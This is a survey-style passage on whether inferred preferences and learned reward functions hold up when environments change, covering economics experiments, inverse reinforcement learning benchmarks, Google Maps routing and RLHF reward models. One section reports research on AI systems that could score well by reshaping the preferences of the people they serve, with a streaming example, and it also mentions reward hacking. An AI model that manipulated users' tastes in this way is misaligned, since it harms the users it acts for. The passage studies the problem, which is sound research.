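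Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010), in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, simulated a full economy in which people had limited ways to insure themselves against bad luck and could not choose to work just a few more hours. They generated data under several tax and spending regimes and fitted a model with a single representative household to each dataset. The estimated preferences and technology changed with the regime, and the fitted model seemed to need random shocks to people's tastes.

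The later version, *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, reports that the errors in predicting a new regime's effects were also large compared with the model's own margins of error. Those margins allow for limited data, but not for the possibility that the parameters will change. More data would narrow the margins without correcting the forecast.

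Real data show similar patterns. Schorfheide used a standard labour-supply formula to infer Americans' willingness to work in each quarter from 1949 to 2003, given their hours, pay, consumption and taxes. The inferred willingness rose by about 1% when the tax rate on labour rose by one percentage point, though higher taxes seem unlikely to make people keener to work.

One possible explanation is that hours respond less to taxes than the formula assumes. If hours did not respond at all, the taste parameter would have to rise enough to cancel the predicted fall. At a tax rate of 30%, with wages and consumption unchanged, that rise would be 0.95% for each point of tax, close to what Schorfheide found. But the results were similar when Schorfheide assumed that hours were only a quarter as responsive, even though the same calculation then gives a rise of only about 0.5%. So something else is probably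 missing from the formula too.

### The day-care fine

In all these cases, people's tastes could have stayed the same, but *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an intervention that may have changed people's motives. Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents sometimes collected their children late, which forced a teacher to stay behind. From the fifth week, six of the centres charged parents 10 shekels (less than $3) each time they were at least ten minutes late, while the other four charged nothing.

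Lateness increased at the centres with the fine, roughly doubling after a few weeks, but did not increase at the others. When the centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17, lateness stayed at the higher level for the remaining four weeks.

A fine is a known payment, so the usual calculation subtracts it from the reward for being late and predicts less lateness. Suppose a parent is late on 10% of afternoons and the fine is worth 0.3 units of reward. The logit rule then predicts that lateness will fall to about 8%. If it rises to 20% instead, the reward for being late, apart from the fine, must have gone up by about 1.1 units. This doesn't contradict the theorem about known payments, which covers only ambiguity in a reward that stays the same.

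Gneezy and Rustichini suggest two explanations. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Removing the fine then cut the price to zero, but parents still saw the extra time as a service. Alternatively, parents may not have known at first what would happen to someone who was often late, and perhaps feared that the centre would expel the child. They could then have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse was likely. In that case, the fine changed their beliefs about the environment but not their preferences.

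The experiment is small, and we can't tell from it which of these explanations is right. Many other fines and charges reduce the behaviour they target. Still, the experiment shows that the size of a payment may not be enough to predict its effect, and that undoing an intervention may not restore the old behaviour.

### Telling the explanations apart

If a parameter seemed to change because the model left something out, adding the missing part should make the parameter stay constant, as it did when Cogley and Sbordone let trend inflation drift. The parameter should also return to its old value when the old circumstances return, as the price-setting parameter did after the 1970s. In that case the remedy is a better model, and there is no need to decide which of two sets of preferences to respect.

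A shift in the balance of power within a group should change the members' joint decisions but not their individual choices. An experiment could pay the same grant to mothers in some villages and to fathers in others, with mothers attending the classes in both. If the classes explain the changes in diet, it shouldn't matter who receives the money. An IRL algorithm that learned one reward from a family's shopping couldn't represent such a shift. It would need a separate reward for each person and a weight that could change.

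A real change in preferences should appear in the choices of a single person with the same options and information as before. Information is the hardest part to hold constant. The day-care centres could have told all parents from the start exactly what would happen if they were late. If a fine had still increased lateness, the reason could not have been that parents stopped fearing an unknown penalty.

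### When a machine can change the preferences it serves

When preferences change, an economist can estimate them again. A machine that acts for someone has a further problem, because its own actions may have caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that designers overlook this problem when they assume fixed preferences. They extend the Markov decision process by making the person's current reward function part of the state, so that the machine's actions can alter it. A machine trained to satisfy whatever preferences people have at the time can then score well by changing those preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

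Suppose a streaming service chooses what a viewer sees on ten evenings. A documentary is worth 3 units to the viewer and a gossip show 1. After two evenings of gossip shows, the viewer's tastes change, and from then on a gossip show is worth 4 and a documentary 0. The table gives the total for the ten evenings, depending on which preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Only documentaries | Only gossip shows |
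|---|---|---|
| Those the viewer has each evening | 30 | 34 |
| Those the viewer had at the start | 30 | 10 |
| Those the viewer has at the end | 30 | 40 |

The service should change the viewer's tastes if it is judged by each evening's preferences or by the final ones, but not if it is judged by the original ones. A service that always follows the original preferences would prevent even changes that many people would be glad to have made, though that standard may seem safer. For example, the second option could be a series of demanding concerts that the viewer gradually learns to love, and the numbers could be exactly the same.

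Carroll and colleagues weigh several other options. A machine could follow the preferences that the person would have developed without it, but someone has to estimate those preferences, and people's tastes can change for the worse without any machine. It could ignore the future and satisfy only the person's immediate wishes. This removes the incentive to plan a change in the person's tastes, but it makes the machine less useful, and the machine may still change those tastes by accident. Designers could give priority to one set of preferences, such as those the person holds after careful reflection, if they can justify the choice. Or the machine could act only when the result is better than doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have, a cautious rule that could prevent it from doing much at all. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each option they examined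 either permits influence that people would object to or is too averse to risk.

More data on the viewer's choices would not show whether the service should change the viewer's tastes. That depends on how good life is with one set of tastes compared with another, which choices between shows don't reveal. Suppose that, with the original tastes, a documentary is really worth 4 and a gossip show 2. If the viewer picks a show each evening without considering how tastes might change, every choice stays the same, because the gap between the two shows is still 2. But judged by each evening's preferences, ten documentaries are now worth 40 and ten gossip shows 36, so the service should leave the viewer's tastes alone.

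## Structured models and flexible algorithms compared on new populations

A structural model may still forecast better than the alternatives even if its parameters drift. The main alternative today is a flexible machine-learning algorithm, which learns how behaviour varies with circumstances without separating preferences from the environment. Researchers have compared the two on new groups of people. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the methods had different data and tasks.

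### Lotteries in 44 groups of people

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) used experiments in which people valued simple lotteries. A typical question is what guaranteed payment would be as good as a 50% chance of $10. The answers came from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers, one of which covered 30 countries.

They tested two economic models. In *expected utility*, people weight the worth of each prize by its probability, and a single parameter describes how much they dislike risk. *Cumulative prospect theory* also lets people distort the probabilities. If a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, and both are gains, its worth is

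w(p) v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) v(z₂),

where v(z) = z^α and w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ). The function v acts as a reward function for money, and w describes a systematic way of misjudging the odds. A fourth parameter covers losses.

The flexible algorithms have no such formula. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $15, and predicts the average answer in each group. The other algorithm, kernel regression, predicts mostly from the answers to similar lotteries.

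When the training and test data came from the same group of people, each algorithm beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, cumulative prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the smallest error that any method achieved when fitted directly to the target group. A score of 1 means that the method did as well as that best one. The forest's best transfers were as good as those of cumulative prospect theory, but its worst were much worse. The 5th percentile score was 1.02 for both methods, while the 95th percentile score was 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and 6.42 for the forest.

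The random forest did poorly mainly because the lotteries were new, not because the people were. In the study of 30 countries, almost everyone valued the same 27 lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested only on the groups in that study, the methods had indistinguishable ranges of error, and only a small gap remained after adjusting for how predictable each group was.

A version of their example shows why. Suppose people in one group value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and people in another value it at $4. Expected utility and a decision tree trained on the first group both predict $3 for the second, so they are equally wrong. Now suppose a third group faces a lottery that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. The tree has seen only one answer, so it predicts $3 again. Expected utility, with the dislike of risk that fits the first answer, predicts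 about $10.87. (The paper gives 10.8, based on a parameter that doesn't fit the $3 answer.)

The prizes and their odds are part of the environment, while rewards may differ from person to person. The economic models therefore helped when the environment changed but not when the people did. Ideally, a structural parameter would behave this way, but these are one-off choices with no later consequences, so potential shaping can't arise.

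More varied training data can partly replace the economic structure. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the odds varied. A forest trained on one of these groups had about 5.5 times the error of cumulative prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times when trained on one of the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap.

The winning model, cumulative prospect theory, is not very restrictive. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a restrictiveness scale on which a model scores 0 if it can fit any pattern and 1 if it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. Cumulative prospect theory scores only 0.28 for lotteries with two prizes. Its success here is better evidence for describing lotteries by their prizes and odds than for its particular account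 of how people distort probabilities. Liang also lists tasks where economic models predict much less well than machine learning even when the setting stays the same, such as predicting how people first play an unfamiliar game.

### Forecasting school attendance in Mexico

The evidence on cash transfers looks more favourable to flexible algorithms at first. Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, trained five algorithms on PROGRESA families who were not receiving grants and predicted school attendance among those who were. Todd and Wolpin had fitted their structural model to the same groups of families. The algorithms' average errors ranged from 2.15 to 2.54 percentage points, compared with 2.76 for the structural model.

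The table compares the structural model with Adaboost, the most accurate algorithm. Adaboost builds trees in sequence, giving more weight each time to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. The figures are average errors in percentage points for girls and boys.

| Children | Structural model | Adaboost |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 6–11 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Aged 12–15 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Aged 12–15 and behind at school | 1.1 | 2.7 |
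| Aged 13–15, behind, primary school finished | 7.8 | 1.2 |

Adaboost's overall lead depends on the last row, which covers the smallest groups. The structural model was clearly better for the broader groups of older children. Chen also kept some families that Todd and Wolpin had left out, so the two forecasts have slightly different targets.

More seriously, these are errors in predicting attendance, not in predicting the effect of the grant. The algorithms had no variable for the grant, so it could affect their predictions only through household income. As Chen acknowledges, two of the five missed the grant's effect altogether. A third, a form of regression called LASSO, gave income so little weight that a grant of 2,000 pesos a year would change predicted attendance by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

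An algorithm could ignore the grant and lose very little accuracy. In Chen's data, 77.0% of boys aged 12 to 15 in the treated group attended school in 1998, compared with 76.9% in the control group. One of the algorithms that ignored income predicted 77.6% for the treated boys. Chen concludes that the Lucas critique may not matter much for programmes of this kind, but this test is poor support for that because an algorithm can pass it without responding to the programme.

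Chen also simulated each family's decisions from the year of marriage onward. For the control families in 1997, the structural model's largest error was 7.9 points, while the algorithms' largest errors ranged from 12.8 to 38.7. These simulations also required predictions of income, pregnancies and failed school years, and errors in one year carried over into the next. Chen attributes the algorithms' poor results mainly to those extra predictions, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each method predicts the choice of school.

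### Deciding whom to pay in Morocco

*Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2019) uses a task that does require predicting the response to a grant. A hypothetical official in Morocco must decide which children should be eligible for school grants. Each method recommends an eligibility rule, which is then evaluated with data from a randomized trial in Morocco to see how well it would have worked.

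They valued an extra year of school at about $1,000 and subtracted the cost of the grants. The grants also go to children who would have enrolled anyway, so paying a group is worthwhile only if its enrolment rises enough to cover the cost of all its grants. Most young children were already at school, so paying everyone was expensive.

The methods could use all the data from the Mexican trial, including the treated families, but only half of the Moroccan control group, and they drew on different parts of these data. Two methods carried over effects measured in Mexico, one with simple averages by age and sex and the other with a random forest that also used schooling, family and parents' education. The other two, both structural, were a flexible version of Todd and Wolpin's matching method and a dynamic model based on that of Attanasio and colleagues.

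The last column of the table gives each rule's net benefit relative to the age-and-sex rule, in percentage points of enrolment after subtracting costs.

| Method | Main source of data | Children paid | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages by age and sex | Mexican trial | 13% | 0 |
| Dynamic structural model | Moroccan families without grants | 0.1% | −0.4 |
| Random forest | Mexican trial | 38% | −1.8 |
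| Flexible structural model | Moroccan families without grants | 45% | −4.6 |
| Pay everyone | None | 100% | −6.5 |

The difference between the top two is well within the margin of error. Liang's review cites this work as evidence that structural models give better recommendations than black-box methods in new places, but that holds for only one of the two structural models, since the other did worse than the forest. The results cover a single pair of countries, and Gechter and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

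The dynamic model's success is also less impressive than its rank suggests. It recommended paying almost nobody because it predicted that the gains would rarely cover the cost. A model that assumed grants had no effect would have recommended nearly the same thing and scored about as well.

The two studies of cash transfers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chen's algorithms learned from thousands of records of similar Mexican children and predicted attendance no more than a year ahead, which didn't require knowing who would respond to a grant. Gechter and colleagues' forest had to identify the children who would respond, using patterns learned in another country. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the forest picked up quirks of how PROGRESA worked in Mexico. The dynamic model had the advantage of local data, so its better score can't be attributed solely to its assumptions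 about preferences. The age-and-sex averages, which used no model of preferences and had very little flexibility, did as well as any other method.

### Using a wrong theory as a starting point

Researchers can combine the two approaches. In *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models*, Mao and Xu (2020) simulated shoppers who respond strongly to relative prices, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, and fitted a structural model that wrongly fixed this elasticity at two-thirds. A simple curve fitted the data better within the observed range of prices but predicted very badly outside it. The structural model did much better outside the range, despite its error, because it still required demand to fall as the price rose. A forest that combined the two did well both inside and outside the range.

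*Teaching Economics to the Machines* reports a similar gain with real data on option prices. Its method trains a neural network first on data simulated from a structural model and then on market data. This network substantially outperformed both the structural model and networks trained only on market data. Liang describes another approach, in which Peterson and colleagues kept the form of prospect theory but let a neural network learn the shapes of v and w. This predicted choices between lotteries better than the usual formulas.

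### General-purpose predictors of human choice

A more ambitious way to do without explicit preferences is to train one large model on behaviour in many environments. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a commentary by Pirolli and others, argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur is in effect a policy copied from far more environments than usual.

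That variety seems to help. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur also matched human behaviour better than Llama 3.1 and existing cognitive models on tasks that were not in its training data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests Centaur and much smaller models on further experiments. In a planning experiment, Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 63%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model with less than a hundredth as many parameters reached 77%. In an experiment on loss aversion, Centaur's figure was only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best smaller model did hardly better.

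These scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice after seeing that person's earlier choices in the same task. Someone forecasting the effect of a new toll has no record of how drivers behave under it, so the model must generate the whole sequence of choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur this way and found that it often failed to behave like people, even in tasks it was trained on. In one task, people have either one or six free choices between options with uncertain payoffs. With six, it makes sense to explore first and use what was learned later. Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model did, but its own choices didn't show the effect of having more choices left. In a task where the correct rule changes without warning, it kept following the old rule much more often than people do.

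Some evidence favors Centaur. In the *two-step task*, a first choice usually leads to one state but sometimes to another, and only the second choice can earn a reward. Some people take these odds into account, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes results from Binz and colleagues in which Centaur, making its own choices, reproduced the human mixture of these strategies. Centaur can therefore imitate some planning, but predicting people's next choices well doesn't establish that it will do so in a new environment.

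An experiment on language models comes closer to testing whether learned preferences carry over. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models personas with intended preferences and had them play three games about sharing resources. It inferred preferences and decision errors from the choices in one game and used them to predict the choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that used the intended preferences and assumed perfect play. Part of the advantage may come from allowing for mistakes, which the predictions assuming perfect play did not do.

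The results depended on which game supplied the data. Choices in a game where the group must avert a shared loss gave better predictions for the other two games than those games gave for each other. Choices about drawing on a shared resource transferred poorly to a game about contributing to a common fund. For every language model tested, the outcomes predicted from those choices were less accurate than the benchmark's.

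## Experiments with learned rewards in simulators and on roads

In a simulator, researchers know the true reward function because they write it themselves, whereas they can't look up a real person's. In a typical experiment, they train an expert on the true reward, and an IRL algorithm infers a reward from the expert's behaviour alone. The researchers then change the environment, train a new agent on the inferred reward, and score that agent with the true reward. Transfer is good if it scores about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

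### Two adversarial methods

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks together. One is a policy, which controls a copy of the expert. The other is a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability D(s,a) that an action came from the expert and not from the copy. The copy earns more for actions that look like the expert's. According to Rawat and Rust, the best possible discriminator is

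D(s,a) = d_E(s,a) / [d_E(s,a) + d_π(s,a)],

where d_E(s,a) is how often the expert takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less, and d_π(s,a) is the same frequency for the copy. If an action makes up 4% of the expert's behaviour and 1% of the copy's, D is 0.8, and the copy learns to take that action more often.

These frequencies depend on the transition law as well as on what the expert wants. A traveller who can walk to the station spends time there, while one whose path is closed doesn't, even if both have the same reward. The signal also fades as training succeeds. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that once the copy matches the expert, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for every action. An agent trained on that final discriminator would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

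Their own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / [exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)].

Here π(a|s) is the copy's own probability of taking the action, so only f has to be learned. When the copy matches the expert, D is again 0.5, but now this makes f equal to the logarithm of the expert's policy. That is the trivial reward from section 2, which fits any behaviour and is useless once the transition law changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two learned parts:

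f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + βh(s′) − h(s).

The function h is there to absorb any potential shaping. After training, the researcher throws h away and keeps g as the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that g then equals the true reward, and h the true value, each up to a constant, under these conditions:

- an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state;
- the true reward depends only on the state;
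- g also depends only on the state;
- a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

Under the first two conditions, the logarithm of the expert's policy has the form r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s), which matches the form of f. The last condition excludes environments such as those where the agent always alternates between two groups of states.

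### The maze and the disabled ant

AIRL became well known through two experiments that changed the transition law. In one, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. It had to go round the left side of a wall during training and the right side in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives Fu and colleagues' reported mean scores over five runs in the changed environments. Higher scores are better.

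| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, policy carried over unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, reward depends only on the state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward. The ant trained with the state-only reward learned to turn its body and crawl on its hind legs, while the copied policy didn't move it forwards at all. But the ant's score was only about 41% of the score achieved with the true reward, so the paper's phrase "optimal or near-optimal" fits the maze result much better than the ant result.

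When the environment didn't change, GAIL and the unrestricted version of AIRL performed about equally well. Restricting AIRL's reward to the state lowered its score on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, to 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the expert. HalfCheetah's true reward includes a penalty for forceful movements, which a state-only reward can't fully represent.

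### When the separation fails

AIRL's conditions rarely hold in economics, as Rawat and Rust note, because the reward from a choice usually depends on the action. A state-only reward can still fit our traveller's behaviour perfectly, as section 2 showed. But after the path closes, it predicts that the traveller will set out on 50% of mornings, when the true figure is 27%. Letting g depend on the action doesn't solve the problem, because a change in h can then offset a change in g, and the data no longer determine either.

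Chance outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose our driver takes the motorway on two mornings, arriving on time once and late once. Once the copy drives exactly as the driver does, the arrival time doesn't show which of them was driving, so the best f is the same for both mornings. But f includes h(s′), which would be higher for arriving on time if h were the true value. So h can't be the true value here, and the proof that g is the true reward no longer applies. The result may still be a good approximation, but this isn't guaranteed.

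*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proposes using adversarial methods only to copy the expert's policy, which they do well. The analyst discards the reward learned along with the policy and computes a new one from the policy, using an explicit assumption such as an anchor action. This allows the reward to depend on the action, but a wrong anchor produces a wrong reward. Another approach is to observe the expert in many environments, as Villin and colleagues did with their mazes.

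Later results for AIRL have been worse than the original ones. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*, an online list of benchmark scores, shows results from May 2026 in which AIRL scored 6 on a normalised scale after transfer to a flipped maze, while two newer methods, NEAR and TRIRL, scored 29 and 96. The list doesn't specify which version of AIRL was tested, which matters a great deal because the unrestricted version did so badly in the original maze.

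*ConTraIRL* (2026) evaluates rewards on new combinations of transition law and goal, which makes the test harder because both change at once. It is also easier in one way, because the learner sees a fifth of the states from one expert run in the new environment. A good score would show that a learned reward can adapt with a little help, which is a weaker claim than saying it stays valid on its own.

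### A new agent in the old environment

A learned reward can fail even if nothing in the environment changes. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. An agent produces short clips of behaviour, a judge picks the better of two clips, and a network fits a reward to these choices. The agent then trains on the new reward, produces more clips, and the cycle repeats. The judge here was a program that applied the logit rule to the true reward, so human inconsistency did not affect the results.

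Researchers usually report how well this first agent performs. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch, in the same environment. On HalfCheetah, they varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more training, the first agent did better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse.

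McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips caused this. A first agent with a lot of training soon becomes good at the task, so most of its clips show good behaviour. The reward network then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but is trained on few examples of how to get from falling over to running. A new agent starts with random movements, where the reward is least reliable.

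A simpler experiment shows the problem more clearly. An agent moved around a grid of 400 squares, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. Some of the learned rewards had high values in the outer room by accident. New agents did much worse than the first agent almost as often as they did much better, and some earned close to nothing. On this grid, averaging the rewards of five separately trained networks was enough to make every new agent do at least as well as the first, because the networks tended to make different mistakes in the outer room.

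This failure differs from those that follow a change in the transition law. A reward distorted only by potential shaping is correct for any agent in the original environment, so training a new agent there can't reveal the distortion. McKinney and colleagues' rewards were already wrong in the original environment, in states the first agent seldom visited. The theorems in sections 2 and 3 exclude this problem by assuming the analyst has seen what happens in every state.

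| Reward | New agent, same environment | New transition law |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL's discriminator after perfect training | Fails | Fails |
| Logarithm of the expert's policy | Works | Generally fails |
| Reward fitted to a narrow range of states | Can fail | Can fail |
| True reward | Works | Works |

The experiments used simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues warn that averaging several networks may not help on larger tasks. Longer training of the first agent also did no such harm on a small grid of 100 squares. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results for a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulators of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulator, however, performance fell when the new agent trained for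 much longer than the agents used during the correction, so the paper recommends training the new agent for the same number of steps. That advice is useful, but a reward that works only for a limited amount of training does not yet accurately describe what the designer wants.

### Whether the reward depends on the right features

In the training maze, reaching the goal and passing to the left of the wall always went together, so a reward for either would have fitted the expert's behaviour. Fu and colleagues separated the two by moving the wall, and found that the action-dependent rewards favoured the old route, which was now blocked. Changing the environment in this way is a good test of which feature a reward depends on, but the researcher has to anticipate the confusion and build an environment that separates the features.

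In a small environment, researchers can also plot the learned reward for every state and compare it with the true one. Fu and colleagues did this for 16 states and found that the state-only version of AIRL had recovered the true reward, while the action-dependent version had learned a shaped one. McKinney and colleagues' plots showed the false rewards in the outer room of their environment.

For larger problems, some measures summarise how far apart two rewards are. One of these, EPIC, ignores differences due to scale or potential shaping. On McKinney and colleagues' small grid, the EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but new agents did no worse. The distance also depends on which transitions the researcher includes. If they come mainly from the expert's behaviour, an error elsewhere will hardly affect it.

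With human data, there is no true reward to compare the learned one with. Rawat and Rust describe work by Yuebing Liang and colleagues (2025), who trained a simple logit model to reproduce the choices of a policy learned with AIRL. The logit model's coefficients make the neural network easier to understand by showing how the policy responds to each feature. But they describe the policy, not the reward, so they may combine people's tastes with the conditions those people faced.

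### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published use of IRL on human behaviour. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are the turns between them. The reward for each turn is zero or negative and depends on predicted travel time, distance, road surface and similar features. According to Rawat and Rust, the final model has 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips.

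A reward is much more convenient than a policy here. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of policies would need an entry for every combination of junction and destination, while a single table of rewards works for every destination. Google can compute the rewards in advance and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

The global model matched the driver's exact route on 49.6% of trips, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed rule that combined travel time with penalties. This is a relative improvement of 15.9%. The paper reports a 24.1% improvement for two-wheelers, for which data were available only from some cities. The assumed rule of behaviour made little difference. In the cities used for detailed comparisons, the Boltzmann rule matched 49.9% of driving routes, maximum entropy 50.1%, and the paper's own method 50.3%. That method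 applies the logit rule to the next few turns and assumes that the driver takes the best route after that.

The start and destination change from one trip to the next, while the road network and the result of each turn stay the same. Potential shaping doesn't affect which route is best under this kind of change. The model has no discounting, so the shaping terms along any route from A to B add up to h(B) − h(A), and every route between the two places gains or loses the same amount. The same is true if a road closes and the others still lead where they did before, since closing it only removes an action. The improved match is therefore good evidence that the model captures how drivers trade off the features of a route, but it can't show that the learned reward is free of shaping.

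The study also doesn't transfer learned preferences from one place to another. To make the computation manageable, the researchers divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. The study therefore doesn't show whether drivers in different countries weigh time against distance in the same way. The trips come from people who were using the app for directions, so some of them may have taken a road because the app suggested it. To that extent, the learned reward reflects earlier recommendations as well as drivers' preferences.

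Studies of taxi drivers have a similar design. Zhao and Liang (2023) applied AIRL to taxi routes in Shanghai. Rawat and Rust attribute the success of this work to the road network, where the result of each turn is certain, and to its aim of matching observed trips rather than predicting what drivers would do under changed conditions.

### Unfamiliar drivers and roads

For a self-driving car, the environment includes how the car responds to its controls and how other road users react. Rawat and Rust cite Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who reported that a reward learned by IRL guided a driving policy well in scenarios absent from the training data and generalised across drivers. These scenarios and drivers change the situations the car meets and the preferences the reward represents. New scenarios can be a demanding test because a policy that copies drivers has few examples to follow in them.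 But the transition law stays the same if other road users react as they did in the training data.

A change in those reactions would be a harder test. In city traffic, other drivers may make room for a car that edges towards their lane. A learned reward could fit this behaviour by rewarding the edging itself instead of reaching the new lane. On a road where nobody makes room, a car with this reward might keep edging over, much as the traveller would keep setting out along the closed path. Rawat and Rust warn of a similar problem for a car that learns its reward in a city and then drives in the countryside.

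Two other results from their survey are sometimes relevant to this debate but don't test a learned reward. Lu and colleagues (2023) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, which led to 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone. This suggests that imitation is not enough for difficult situations, whatever the source of the reward. Remonda and colleagues (2021) trained racing agents on a hand-written reward for fast laps. The agents matched human lap times but controlled the car very differently, so good performance on the obvious measure doesn't show that a reward includes everything human drivers care about.

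### Readers who can stop

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (2026), by Lee, Sudhir and Wang, extends AIRL to a case where the reward clearly depends on the action. They used 15 months of records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. At each episode, a reader can pay to continue, wait for free access or give up. The state includes the text of the episodes. As section 2 mentioned, the anchor is that giving up has a reward of zero. Giving up also leads to a final state, which Lee and colleagues assign a value of zero.

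The anchor makes the calculation surprisingly simple. For giving up, both g and the next state's h are zero, so f is just −h(s). After training, f equals the logarithm of the reader's policy, so the value of continuing to have access to the story is minus the logarithm of the probability of giving up. Suppose a reader gives up with probability 0.10 at this episode and 0.05 at the next, and otherwise reads on. The two values are then 2.3 and 3.0. With β = 0.9, the reward for reading this episode is

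log 0.9 + 2.3 − 0.9 × 3.0 ≈ −0.5.

This reader finds the episode slightly tedious but reads it to reach the next one. The reader continues nine times out of ten, so an analyst who ignored future rewards would infer a reward of 2.2 for this episode.

Lee and colleagues found two main groups of readers, those who pay and those who wait, and simulated different pricing schemes for them. Free access to weaker episodes could increase later purchases by keeping readers going until they reached episodes worth paying for, so it made more sense to charge for the most engaging ones.

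According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues also estimated their model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. This is the closest that work on learned rewards has come to the PROGRESA tests. Rawat and Rust give no figures for the result, and how strong a test it was depends on what the experiment changed. If it changed a price, a reward distorted by shaping could have predicted the effect equally well, because a price is a known payment. A new waiting time would be a harder test, because it changes what follows from the decision to wait.

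A simulation with known rewards shows how much this difference can matter. *AIRL-Het*, econirl's documentation for a software version of the method, describes the simulation, which has 61 states, three actions and two groups of readers. The table gives the reward lost by using the learned reward instead of the true one, for whichever group did worse.

| Change | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| An action removed | 0.007 |
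| Rewards shifted by a known amount | 0.015 |
| New transition law | 0.119 |

Even with the anchors, the loss under a new transition law was about eight times the loss after a shift in rewards.

*Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, another paper by Lee, with Vineet Kumar and Sudhir, studies a real change of this kind. An American fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes by different amounts, across 10,000 series and more than a million users. People read more when the wait was shorter. Moderate cuts could also raise revenue, while drastic ones could reduce paid reading. The researchers measured these effects by comparing similar series, without inferring a reward. Using a reward learned before the change to predict which cuts would reduce paid reading would be a harder test than any in the road studies here.

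## Evidence from reward models for language models

Developers of language models also learn reward functions from people's choices, in this case choices between pieces of text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these picks by giving each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

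### Fitting a score to comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, a person prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

P(y beats y′) = exp r(x,y) / [exp r(x,y) + exp r(x,y′)].

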